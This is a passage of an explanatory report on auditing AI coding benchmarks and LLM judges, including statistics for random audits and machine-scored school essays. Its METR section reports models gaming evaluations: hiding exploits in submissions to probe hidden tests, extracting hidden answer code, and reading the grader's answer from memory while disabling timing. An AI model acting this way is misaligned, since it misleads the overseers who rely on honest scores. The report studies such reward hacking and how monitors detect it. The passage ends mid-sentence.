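Reviewers also learned from unexpected successes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description didn't ask for. OpenAI's staff read the model's reasoning and found that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the project the problem was about. The model had information about the answer from its training, but someone who saw only the pass rate would have credited the success to skill.

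OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement, and later withdrew that recommendation too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as possibly broken, based on the problems, their tests and the models' attempts. The flagged problems then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each problem and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each problem and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

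| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 |
| How OpenAI chose which to read | o3 failed to solve them consistently | Automated filter flagged them |
| Problems that engineers read | 138 | 286 |
| Judged flawed | 82 | 249 |
| Share of those read | 59% | 87% |
| Share of the whole set | at least 16% | at least 34% |

With the whole set as the denominator in both audits, SWE-bench Pro looks about twice as bad as the other benchmark, although someone who compared only the headline figures of 59.4% and 30% might conclude that it was about twice as sound. This comparison is rough because the two audits selected problems differently, and nobody in the second audit reviewed the 445 problems that the filter had let through.

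The engineers and the AI agents differed most over tests that checked too little. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all public problems, compared with 4.1% for the agent review. It may have helped that the engineers formed their own view of each problem before seeing the automated analysis. To notice a missing check, a reviewer has to work out what a complete solution would do, because nothing in the test file marks the gap.

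Some flawed problems also inflated scores. The best models had reached 80.3% on the public set, but the engineers judged only 66% of its problems free of faults, so the models must have passed flawed problems amounting to at least 14% of the set. Weak tests could account for up to 9 of those percentage points. The models probably passed the rest by correctly guessing unstated requirements or recalling the original fix.

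In response to such audits, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published ranking include an audit trail. The trail would contain the audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of problems. The second score would be especially useful because it would show whether the flaws change the ranking or only lower all the scores.

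### High scores that came from cheating

An agent can also pass sound tests without doing the work. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a task would take a human expert if the model would succeed at it half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

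A model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on who or what grades the tasks. In the maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difficulty was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same basic agent setup.

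| How METR counted cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The estimates differ so much because the longest tasks have the most influence on where the curve crosses 50%. If the cheating runs count as successes, the crossing point lies far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. If METR leaves them out, several of the most informative long tasks have no data, and the estimate's upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

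METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't specify who or what identified the cheating. Under the general procedure described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, and staff also flag runs by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and settle the scores. If METR followed this procedure in June, programs did much of the searching and people made the final decisions.

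An earlier evaluation gives an idea of how much those decisions matter. In November 2025, METR used GPT-5 to monitor 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27 runs for cheating, and people confirmed 14 of the flags and rejected the other 13. Marking the 14 runs as failures changed the scores of under 4% of all runs, but it lowered the model's estimated time horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

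Reading beyond the flagged runs can reveal more cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how staff noticed that o3's scores on some AI research tasks were suspiciously high. In one task, the model had to write a fast program. It searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already calculated, returned that, and disabled part of the timing. When staff then read every run from the three groups of tasks where they had seen cheating, they found far more of it. Many of the attempts to cheat had failed, so their scores had looked ordinary.

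METR also compared its two ways of finding suspicious runs, a check for high scores and an AI monitor, on runs by an older Claude model. The score check found three cheating runs and the monitor found four. Two of these were the same, so together they found five. Biologists use a similar overlap to estimate how many animals they haven't caught. Here the method gives an estimate of 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cheating runs, one more than the five found. But this assumes that the score check and the monitor miss cases independently. Both could miss subtle cheating that produced an ordinary score and left no obvious trace, so six may well be too low.

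### Knowing what the work is for

The readers in these cases noticed faults that no scoring rule covered because they knew the purpose of the work. The pytest maintainer knew that other developers would have to live with the code. The engineers auditing SWE-bench Verified knew that a function's name usually doesn't matter to the person who reported the problem. METR's staff knew that the request for a fast program was meant to test whether the model could write one.

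What counts as a fault also depends on purpose. Agents in the Northwestern study looked up the official fix online or found a related one in the project's history, and Help Net Security notes that a human developer might reasonably search the history too. This is good practice when a company only wants its software repaired, but it invalidates a test of whether a model can work out a repair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro for this reason after finding models copying solutions from project histories.

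Some work has no test suite that could replace such a judgement. In one task in METR's November 2026 update to its time horizon estimates, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff, who would use such evaluations, judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Once people have named a fault, a program can often look for more examples. The strict tests and unstated requirements that engineers found in SWE-bench Verified became categories in the audit of SWE-bench Pro. When METR tested its GPT-5 monitor on confirmed cheating by earlier models, the monitor caught 95% of the cases. That result is encouraging for known kinds of cheating but is weak evidence about new kinds, which people are most likely to find among the runs that the monitor passed. There were 358 such runs in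 the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation. If someone read 60 of them at random and found no cheating, the rule of three would still allow for about 18 cheating runs among the 358, more than the 14 that had cut the time horizon by an hour.

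## Why can a random audit pass when individual scores are biased?

A random audit compares human labels with automated scores on a random sample of items. Let $d_i$ be the automated score of item $i$ minus its human label. The auditor averages these differences over the $n$ items in the sample and works out the standard error, the typical amount by which that average would vary from one random sample to another:

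$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The audit passes if $\bar{d}$ is less than about two standard errors from zero, because chance alone could then explain the difference. A pass is evidence only about the average score, so individual scores can still be biased. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel, a badly scored group of items can be too small to change the average much, and noise can make a bias look like ordinary disagreement.

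### Opposite errors cancel

Two studies of university essays show errors of this kind. In a Cambridge-led project, three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) marked 761 psychology essays from three UK universities. The project's May 2026 report, OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, found that all three judges marked weak essays up and strong ones down. On average, they gave several points less than human examiners to essays the examiners had marked at 75 out of 100, and several points more to essays marked at 50. The two sets of marks matched on average in the upper 50s to low 60s, near the middle of each university's distribution, so an average over all the essays would hide most of the error.

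A simple model shows how complete the cancellation can be. Suppose the judge pulls every human mark $h$ towards a central mark $c$ and keeps only a fraction $k$ of the distance:

$$\text{automated mark} = c + k(h - c) \qquad\qquad \text{average error} = (k-1)(\bar{h} - c)$$

With $c = 60$ and $k = 0.6$, an essay worth 75 gets 69 and an essay worth 50 gets 54. If the average human mark $\bar{h}$ is also 60, the average error is zero for any $k$. Even a program that gave every essay 60 ($k = 0$) would pass an audit of the average error.

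Errors don't cancel in measures that ignore their direction. The combined mark from the three judges differed from the human mark by an average of 5.2 points at Cambridge and Nottingham and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan. It fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. An auditor who saw these figures would know that individual marks were unreliable, but not that the best students were being marked too low. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* suggests that accuracy varied because the range of marks was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. That fits the model, since a wider range puts more essays far from the centre.

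Errors can also cancel within a single essay when the overall mark is a weighted sum of marks on separate criteria. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven weighted criteria, using four ways of prompting. When GPT-4o received only the essay and the rubric, its average overall mark was 1.2 points above the human average of 66.1, a difference that chance could explain. Yet its average mark for presentation was 8 points too low, which higher marks on other criteria must have offset.

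Most of the other prompts produced overall averages 2 to 7 points too high, so an audit might well have caught those. None of the averages showed how far off the marks for single essays were. Overall marks ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it, and marks for organisation from 37 below to 40 above. When Kay and colleagues repeated the marking of 15 essays five times, GPT-4o's overall marks typically varied by only about 1.5 points, so random error can't account for gaps of 20 points.

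Some of the apparent pull towards the middle would occur even with an unbiased grader, because human marks also contain errors. An essay that receives a 75 is more likely than average to have been marked generously. Suppose the average mark is 60 and 70% of the variation in human marks reflects real differences in quality. Essays with a human mark of 75 then deserve 60 + 0.7 × 15 = 70.5 on average, so a perfect grader would appear to underrate them by 4.5 points. This effect, called regression to the mean, could inflate the results of Kay and colleagues in particular, because a single academic had marked each essay and the researchers chose essays from across the range of those marks.

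Human marking error probably doesn't fully explain the narrow spread of the AI judges' marks in the Cambridge-led study. OpRaise compares the spread of each judge's marks with the spread of human marks, and the ratio ranges from 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham to 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge. If 70% of the variation in human marks is real, a perfect grader's ratio would be √0.7, or 0.84, which is close to Claude's. For human error alone to explain Gemini's ratio, only about 22% of the variation in Cambridge's human marks could be real (0.47² ≈ 0.22), which seems implausibly little for moderated exam marks.

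Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, checked this directly using four sets of English school essays that two trained people had each scored independently. He grouped the essays by the first person's score and measured the judges' errors against the second person's. The two people's random errors are independent, so an overly generous first score no longer makes a judge look too harsh. All 11 judges still compressed the scores on two sets, but the pattern disappeared on another and reversed on the last. The compression is therefore real for some essay tasks, but a developer can't assume that it applies to a new one.

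### A small slice gets diluted

Cancellation needs errors in both directions. A bias that always points the same way can also escape an audit if it affects few items. The average bias is the bias in each group of items, weighted by the group's share:

$$\text{overall bias} = w \times b_{\text{slice}} + (1-w) \times b_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose the company has 10,000 refund chats, 500 of them in Spanish, and the judge wrongly passes 40% of the Spanish chats because it misreads the refund policy in that language. Suppose also that on the other 9,500 chats, the judge disagrees with human reviewers 20% of the time, equally often in each direction.

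| | Spanish chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Wrong passes | 200 | 950 | 1,150 |
| Wrong fails | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Bias in the pass rate | 40 points | 0 | 2 points |
| Expected in an audit of 200: items | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Expected in an audit of 200: wrong passes | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Expected in an audit of 200: wrong fails | 0 | 19 | 19 |

Each difference $d_i$ is +1 for a wrong pass, −1 for a wrong fail and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is about 0.46, so an audit of 200 has a standard error of 0.46/√200, or 3.2 points. A true bias of 2 points is smaller than one standard error. The audit would pass about nine times in ten, and exact agreement would be 79%, close to the 80% expected if Spanish chats were like the rest.

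A sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one wrongly passed Spanish chat. But the readers would see only about four such cases among some 42 disagreements, and they would count them as ordinary errors unless someone noticed that all four were wrongly passed chats in Spanish.

How large would the audit have to be? The usual target is 80% power at the 5% level: an 80% chance of detecting the bias if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For a bias of size $\delta$ and differences with variance $\sigma^2$, the required number of items is approximately

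$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For all chats, $\sigma^2$ is 0.21 and $\delta$ is 0.02, so the audit needs about 4,100 random items. (If the company cares only about these 10,000 chats and not about future ones, about 2,900 are enough, because the sample then covers much of the whole set.) Within the Spanish slice, $\sigma^2$ is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and $\delta$ is 0.40, which gives about a dozen.

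The required sample size grows so fast because it is inversely proportional to the square of the average bias. If the bias affects only one-twentieth of the items, the average bias is one-twentieth as large, which alone would multiply the required sample size by 400. The slightly smaller variance reduces this to about 350.

The formula is rough for a sample as small as a dozen because it assumes the average follows a bell curve. An exact test calculates how likely the split between wrong passes and wrong fails would be if both were equally common. Five errors would all go in the same direction by chance 6.25% of the time, so significance at the 5% level takes at least six wrong passes. A dozen Spanish chats would contain six or more only 33% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes 19 chats, still a tiny fraction of 4,100.

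The original audit contains only about ten Spanish chats, so even an analyst who checked them separately would have about a 17% chance of a significant result. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for checking whether clinical risk models work equally well across patient groups, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. It also reports the smallest difference each comparison could have detected. An audit report could do the same, so that readers don't mistake a nonsignificant result from ten Spanish chats for evidence of no bias.

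Real graders do vary this much between kinds of judgement. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study by Kumar and colleagues of 21 aspects of empathic communication, in which agreement between experts and LLMs, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. A single overall figure would hide several aspects on which the LLM was nearly useless.

### One label has several explanations

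Suppose an LLM judge gives a chat 8 out of 10 and a person gives it 6. The judge may consistently overrate long replies, it may have happened to give an 8 this time, or the person may have missed something good in the chat. With $r$ for the reviewer's error, the difference between the two scores is

$$d = (q + b + e) - (q + r) = b + e - r$$

Scores are compared on the same item so that its quality $q$ cancels. But we can't determine three unknowns from one number, so $d = 2$ could come from any mixture of bias, random error and reviewer error.

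When the automated judge is accurate, reviewer mistakes can account for a large share of the disagreements between them. Suppose reviewers give the wrong verdict on 10% of chats and the judge on 2%, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the reviewer is wrong on 0.10 × 0.98 = 9.8% of chats, and only the judge is wrong on 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8%. The judge is therefore right in about 84% of the disagreements.

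Across many items, an auditor can estimate how much each source contributes. If the three errors are independent, their variances add:

$$\sigma_d^2 = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2 + \sigma_r^2$$

In an invented example with scores out of 10, $\sigma_d$ is 2.0. Rescoring the same chats shows that the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5. When two people score those chats independently, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.4. Both people's errors contribute to that difference, so each person's error has a standard deviation of 1.4/√2, or about 1.0. Subtracting the variances leaves 4.0 − 0.25 − 1.0 = 2.75 for per-item bias, which is a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Bias therefore accounts for most of the variance in the disagreement, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether it explains the gap on any given chat. If the two people share a blind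 spot, the calculation wrongly attributes their shared error to the judge.

### What repeated scoring adds

Rescoring an item isolates the random error if nothing else changes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same pair. About a third of the pairs had no changes, while verdicts on a few were split almost evenly. However, the order of the two answers also varied between trials, so position bias may have caused some of the changes. Norman and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by rerunning each order separately.

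Sunkavalli's study shows how little repeated scoring can help. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Random differences between repeated scores had a variance of 1,877 (a standard deviation of 43 points), while lasting differences between judges had a variance of 7,764 (88 points). About half of the variance between judges came from general strictness or leniency, and most of the rest came from how particular judges reacted to particular essays.

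Averaging three scores divides only the 1,877 by three, so a typical judge's distance from the panel's view of an essay would fall from about 98 points to 92. Sunkavalli summarizes this as "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Even the 88 points exclude any error that all 12 judges share, because that error can't be distinguished from a real difference between essays.

### What matched pairs add

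If an auditor suspects a specific bias, the most direct test is to change the suspected feature and keep everything else the same. The grader scores both versions, and the difference between the scores is

$$(q + b_1 + e_1) - (q + b_2 + e_2) = (b_1 - b_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

Subtracting one score from the other in each pair cancels the unknown quality, and averaging over many pairs shrinks the random errors. This leaves the effect of the feature, which the auditor can estimate without human labels.

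For pass or fail verdicts, the auditor uses McNemar's test, as in the exact calculation for the Spanish chats. The test counts only the pairs in which the verdict changed. Suppose a judge scores 200 answers, then scores copies of them with empty padding added. The padding turns 24 fails into passes and 8 passes into fails. If padding had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur about 0.7% of the time. The padding has raised the pass rate by 16 in 200, or 8 percentage points.

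Matching also greatly reduces the number of answers that need scoring. Suppose quality varies between answers with a standard deviation of 2 points and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing 50 long answers with 50 unrelated short ones estimates the effect of length with a standard error of about 0.41. With 50 matched pairs, the standard error is 0.10 if the effect is the same for every answer. The unmatched comparison would need 17 times as many answers to be as precise, and it would still be misleading if long answers tended to be better.

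Testing for a bias requires versions of an answer that differ in only one respect, and these are hard to make. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of ways to reduce judges' biases, compared plain-prose answers to versions that presented the same content with headings and bullet points. Originally, the formatted version always came first in the prompt, so a preference for formatting could not be distinguished from a preference for the first answer. A revision added 50 pairs with the positions reversed.

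The effect of length is even harder to isolate, because extra words usually add content. The same study therefore paired some answers with expanded versions and others with truncated ones. A judge that simply favors length should prefer the longer answer in both cases, while one that responds to quality should prefer the complete answer to the truncated one but give no credit for padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* used a cruder but cleaner test, adding the same meaningless text to answers. Its measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models, so the better judges were less biased but still affected.

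The stated author is the easiest feature to vary because the text can stay the same. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four LLMs make 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements, changing only the author named in the prompt. Without an author, the models largely agreed with one another. When the prompt attributed a statement to a Chinese person, all four agreed with the statement less, and DeepSeek's model showed the largest drop. An audit that used only anonymous text would have missed this bias. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applied the same method to judges' scores, adding notes such as one attributing an answer to "a known extremist".

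Matched pairs can also reveal bias in errors that might be expected to be random. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, slang and missing punctuation to 3,822 short texts. Each text answered a question that invited a stereotype, such as which of two employees lacked stamina, and four judges decided whether the text sided with one person or stayed neutral. Verdicts that changed from "neutral" to "takes a side" outnumbered the reverse by up to 120 to 1.

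Ryu and colleagues tested this against an even split, which is too lenient a benchmark. A neutral verdict that changes must become a verdict for one side, but a verdict for one side can become either neutral or a verdict for the other side. Random changes would therefore produce a ratio of about two to one, still far below 120. The effect was much weaker in the more robust judges. With a realistic number of typos, GPT-5.4 changed only about 2% of its verdicts, compared with 11% for Llama 3.1 8B.

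These tests show that a feature affects the score, but not which of the two scores is right, so Ryu and colleagues describe their result as a measure of stability, not correctness. Someone also has to suspect a feature before testing it. Nobody would have made a matched pair for the Spanish chats without already wondering whether language affected the score.

### The case for random audits

A random audit doesn't require the auditor to suspect where the errors are. A company that suspected long chats and audited only those would learn almost nothing about Spanish ones. In a random audit, every item has the same chance of selection, so over repeated samples, the average difference between automated and human scores equals the average difference in the whole set. This holds however the errors are distributed and whatever caused them. Kim points out that the auditor controls the chance of selection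 and therefore knows it precisely, so the estimate is valid even if a statistical model of how automated scores relate to human ones is wrong.

When a bias affects most items in the same direction, a random audit finds it quickly. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays an average of 189 points lower than people did. Its errors had a standard deviation of about 150 points, so a random audit of 20 essays would have a standard error of about 34 and would very probably detect the bias. Correlation with human scores would not reveal it, because the correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges, although their average scores ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 points above it.

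Often the average is also what the user needs. If the company only wants to know its overall pass rate, a bias of 2 points may be acceptable, in which case the audit gave the correct result. Rankings can be accurate even with larger errors. In *Judging the Judges*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 13 judge models mark trivia answers from nine other models. The small Mistral 7B agreed with people much less well than GPT-4 Turbo did on individual answers, yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, because its errors were similar for every model and largely cancelled out in the comparison. An accurate ranking still doesn't help a customer whose own chat was misjudged.

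An auditor can also oversample one group while still choosing chats at random. Suppose the company draws 100 Spanish chats and 100 others at random, then weights the two results by 5% and 95% to estimate the overall bias. The standard error of the overall estimate rises from 3.2 to 4.3 points, but the standard error for Spanish chats is 4.9 points, small enough to make a 40-point bias obvious.

### Searching many slices

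An auditor who doesn't know which slice to suspect can test all of them, but each test brings its own risk of a false alarm. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm among $m$ independent tests of unbiased slices is

$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1 - 0.95^m$$

If a grader has no bias and each slice of the chats is tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% for 20 independent slices and over 99% for 100. Someone who splits the chats by language, length, product, time of day and customer type can easily reach 100 slices, and should expect about five "significant" biases even if the grader has none.

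The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 slices, a result counts only if its p-value (the chance of a difference at least that large in an unbiased slice) is 0.0025 or less. This keeps the risk of any false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection but is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* applied Holm's method to 18 comparisons between successive versions of judges, and only two improvements remained significant.

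The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts a few false alarms in exchange for finding more real biases. It limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one in position $k$ with $k \times 0.05/m$, and finds the last one that falls below its threshold. That slice and all those ranked above it get a flag. Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented search of 20 slices, in which the other 15 are above 0.05:

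| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Without correction, all five slices would get a flag. Bonferroni and Holm flag only one, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three.

The right choice depends on how the audit will be used. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that false flags do less harm than false certificates of good performance. It therefore controls the share of false flags when searching for problem groups, and uses the stricter protection when certifying that every group is fine. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses Benjamini–Hochberg for flagging, and lets the auditor test whether a group's disparity exceeds a chosen tolerance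 instead of zero. For an LLM judge, a false flag might take up an afternoon of reading, whereas a false certificate could leave thousands of wrong scores in place.

Another approach is to measure how large the biggest difference would be by chance. Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for judges' strictness would change their ranking by agreement with people. Among 66 pairs of judges, 16 seemed to swap places. He then shuffled the corrections among the judges many times and recorded the largest swap in each shuffle. It was below 0.107 on his agreement scale in 95% of the shuffles. The largest swap with the actual corrections was 0.029, so the 16 swaps could have arisen by chance.

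Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of human labels needed. Suppose the company divides its chats into 20 equal slices of 500. With the Bonferroni threshold, the exact test needs ten wrong passes and no wrong fails, which raises the requirement for a slice like the Spanish one from 19 chats to 30, or 600 across all 20 slices. A plain random audit of 600 chats would include about 30 from each slice, so a moderately larger random audit could find the Spanish problem if someone analysed it by slice. Subtler problems require far more labels. For a 10-point bias in a slice where 20% of verdicts are wrong, the approximate formula gives about 280 chats per slice, or 5,700 in all.

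Auditors can use fewer human labels by searching first with little correction for multiple comparisons, then testing each suspicious slice on new items. The new items are essential because a slice is flagged for its high error rate on the old ones, which may be partly due to luck. Among 100 unbiased slices, the search would falsely flag about five. A new test at the 5% level would clear each of those with 95% probability, and would need about 20 human labels per slice if the suspected bias is as large as the one in Spanish.

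## What happened when school tests were scored by machine and checked by people?

State school tests use human checks on a large enough scale that small samples are no longer the problem. People in Massachusetts score tens of thousands of essays that a machine has already scored, and people in Texas score millions of responses. Schools in both states still found scores that changed when someone reread the pupil's work.

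### A fault in one essay in 536

In 2025, a technical fault in automated scoring gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the MCAS, the Massachusetts state test. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Lowell elementary school teacher noticed in mid-July that some pupils' scores didn't fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of them. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The state releases preliminary results so that districts can report such discrepancies, and after Lowell's report the state's contractor had the affected essays rescored. The article says one or two pupils were affected in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 errors would average nearly ten per district.

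People had been checking some of the engine's scores all along. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a program scores every essay first in grades 3 to 8, and trained scorers then score 10% of them. In grade 10, every essay gets one automated and one human score. If the 10% rate applied to all 750,000 essays and the faults were evenly spread, people would have checked 75,000 essays, about 140 of them with faulty scores.

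That is plenty of faulty essays, but they would barely change an agreement rate. Even if all 140 turned agreements into disagreements, the rate would fall by 140/75,000, or 0.19 percentage points. If people and the program normally agree on 70% of essays, which is a guess, the standard error of the rate is 0.17 points, so the fall would be about as large as ordinary sampling variation. The 140 would also be mixed in with some 22,500 routine disagreements. The published accounts do not include the results of the 10% check. Scorers may have recorded large gaps that nobody followed up, or the sample may have contained few of the affected essays when the fault occurred.

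Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% might not be enough for high-stakes results. But a 20% check would have included about 280 faulty essays among 150,000, and the agreement rate would have fallen by the same 0.19 percentage points. A list of the largest gaps between human and automated scores would probably have helped more, because a difference of opinion is unlikely to explain a 0 beside a 6. Errors of one or two points, like those in the other two Lowell essays, would still have looked ordinary. The teacher could notice them because teachers know roughly how well each pupil writes.

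### How Texas divides the work

In December 2023, Texas began using an automated engine built by the testing company Cambium to score written answers. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the engine scored all 9.69 million responses pupils wrote to 16 short-answer and eight essay questions on that spring's reading and writing tests. People rescored 28.2% of them without seeing the engine's score, and the human score became final. State officials estimated that using people alone would take four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

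Responses reached people by three routes:

- A random draw selected about 10%, as a check on both the engine and the human scorers.
- Expert scorers received responses that looked unusual, such as those with many words absent from the engine's training data. These made up 2.3% of the total.
- Low-confidence responses made up 16.4%. A separate statistical model predicted, from the pattern of the engine's outputs, whether its score would match the final human score. Responses in the lowest tenth went to people.

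The low-confidence share exceeded a tenth because two successive versions of the engine each flagged responses. Cambium had trained the first version on trial questions from 2022 and 2023. Pupils sat the tests from 7 to 19 April 2024. The state had planned for the engine to be retrained during that window, but Cambium retrained it a few days after testing closed, using part of the random sample. The new version then rescored everything, so that the final scores would reflect how pupils had written and how people had scored that spring.

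This reuse of the random sample makes the results harder to interpret. The retraining set contained 29% of the sampled short answers and 17% of the sampled essays. Most of the set was used for training, and the rest was held out for testing. The agency judged the engine on the full random sample, including the responses used to train it. It also reports results for the held-out responses alone, where agreement on short answers was slightly higher, at 87.8% compared with 87.1%. But the retraining set consisted mainly of responses on which two human scorers had agreed, so the held-out responses were probably easier to score than average.

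Some responses never reached a person. The engine gave a zero to essays of eight words or fewer, essays that were at least 80% copied from the passage or question, and a few other kinds. About 10% of essays, or 320,000, got a zero this way, and in grade 3 the share was nearly 16%. These rules ran before the random draw, so the audit couldn't test them. If a child quoted the passage at length, added a good argument, and wrongly got a zero, the error would not have appeared in the agreement figures.

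### What counted as a pass

The agency set three criteria for short answers. The engine's exact agreement with the final human score could be at most 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two people. Its weighted kappa could be at most 0.10 below theirs. This is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large gaps more:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between the two scores}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

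Finally, the average human score $\bar{h}$ and the average automated score $\bar{a}$ had to be close relative to $s$, the standard deviation of the scores:

$$\left|\frac{\bar{h} - \bar{a}}{s}\right| \le 0.15$$

Two people score each essay from 0 to 3 for ideas and from 0 to 2 for conventions, such as grammar and spelling. Adding their scores gives totals out of 6 and 4. For these totals, the agency required a weighted kappa of at least 0.70 and the same closeness between average scores, but set no minimum for exact agreement.

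All 24 questions passed on the random sample. The low-confidence responses were a different matter:

| | Random sample | Low-confidence sample |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: exact agreement, two people | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Short answers: exact agreement, engine and people | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Short answers: weighted kappa, two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Short answers: weighted kappa, engine and people | 0.86 | 0.61 |
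| Essays, ideas: exact agreement, engine and people | 49–59% | 33–50% |
| Essays, conventions: exact agreement, engine and people | 54–61% | 27–44% |
| Essays, both parts: weighted kappa, engine and people | 0.81–0.92 | 0.38–0.76 |

The confidence flags identified responses that the engine scored badly. People had trouble with these responses too, but their exact agreement on short answers fell by only 6 points, while the engine's fell by 15. Human scores replaced the engine's on all the flagged responses, which changed the scores of roughly 290,000 short answers. Two people disagreed on a fifth of low-confidence short answers, so many of those changes replaced one debatable score with another.

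The low-confidence sample also shows biases that don't appear in the random sample. On one grade 7 short-answer question, people and the engine both averaged 1.22 points out of 2 in the random sample. On 69,562 low-confidence answers to the same question, people averaged 1.29 and the engine 1.07, so the engine must have scored other answers slightly too high. On a grade 3 question, the engine scored the low-confidence answers too high, averaging 1.34 compared with 1.15 for people. The difference on low-confidence answers averages only 0.02 standard deviations across all 16 short-answer questions, but it reaches 0.37 on one of them.

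### How much bias could pass?

On short answers, the engine agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. This sounds like proof that it was as good as a human scorer, but it is weaker than that. If $\sigma_r$ is the typical size of a person's random error and $\sigma_b$ is the typical size of the engine's per-item bias, the variance of the difference between two scores is

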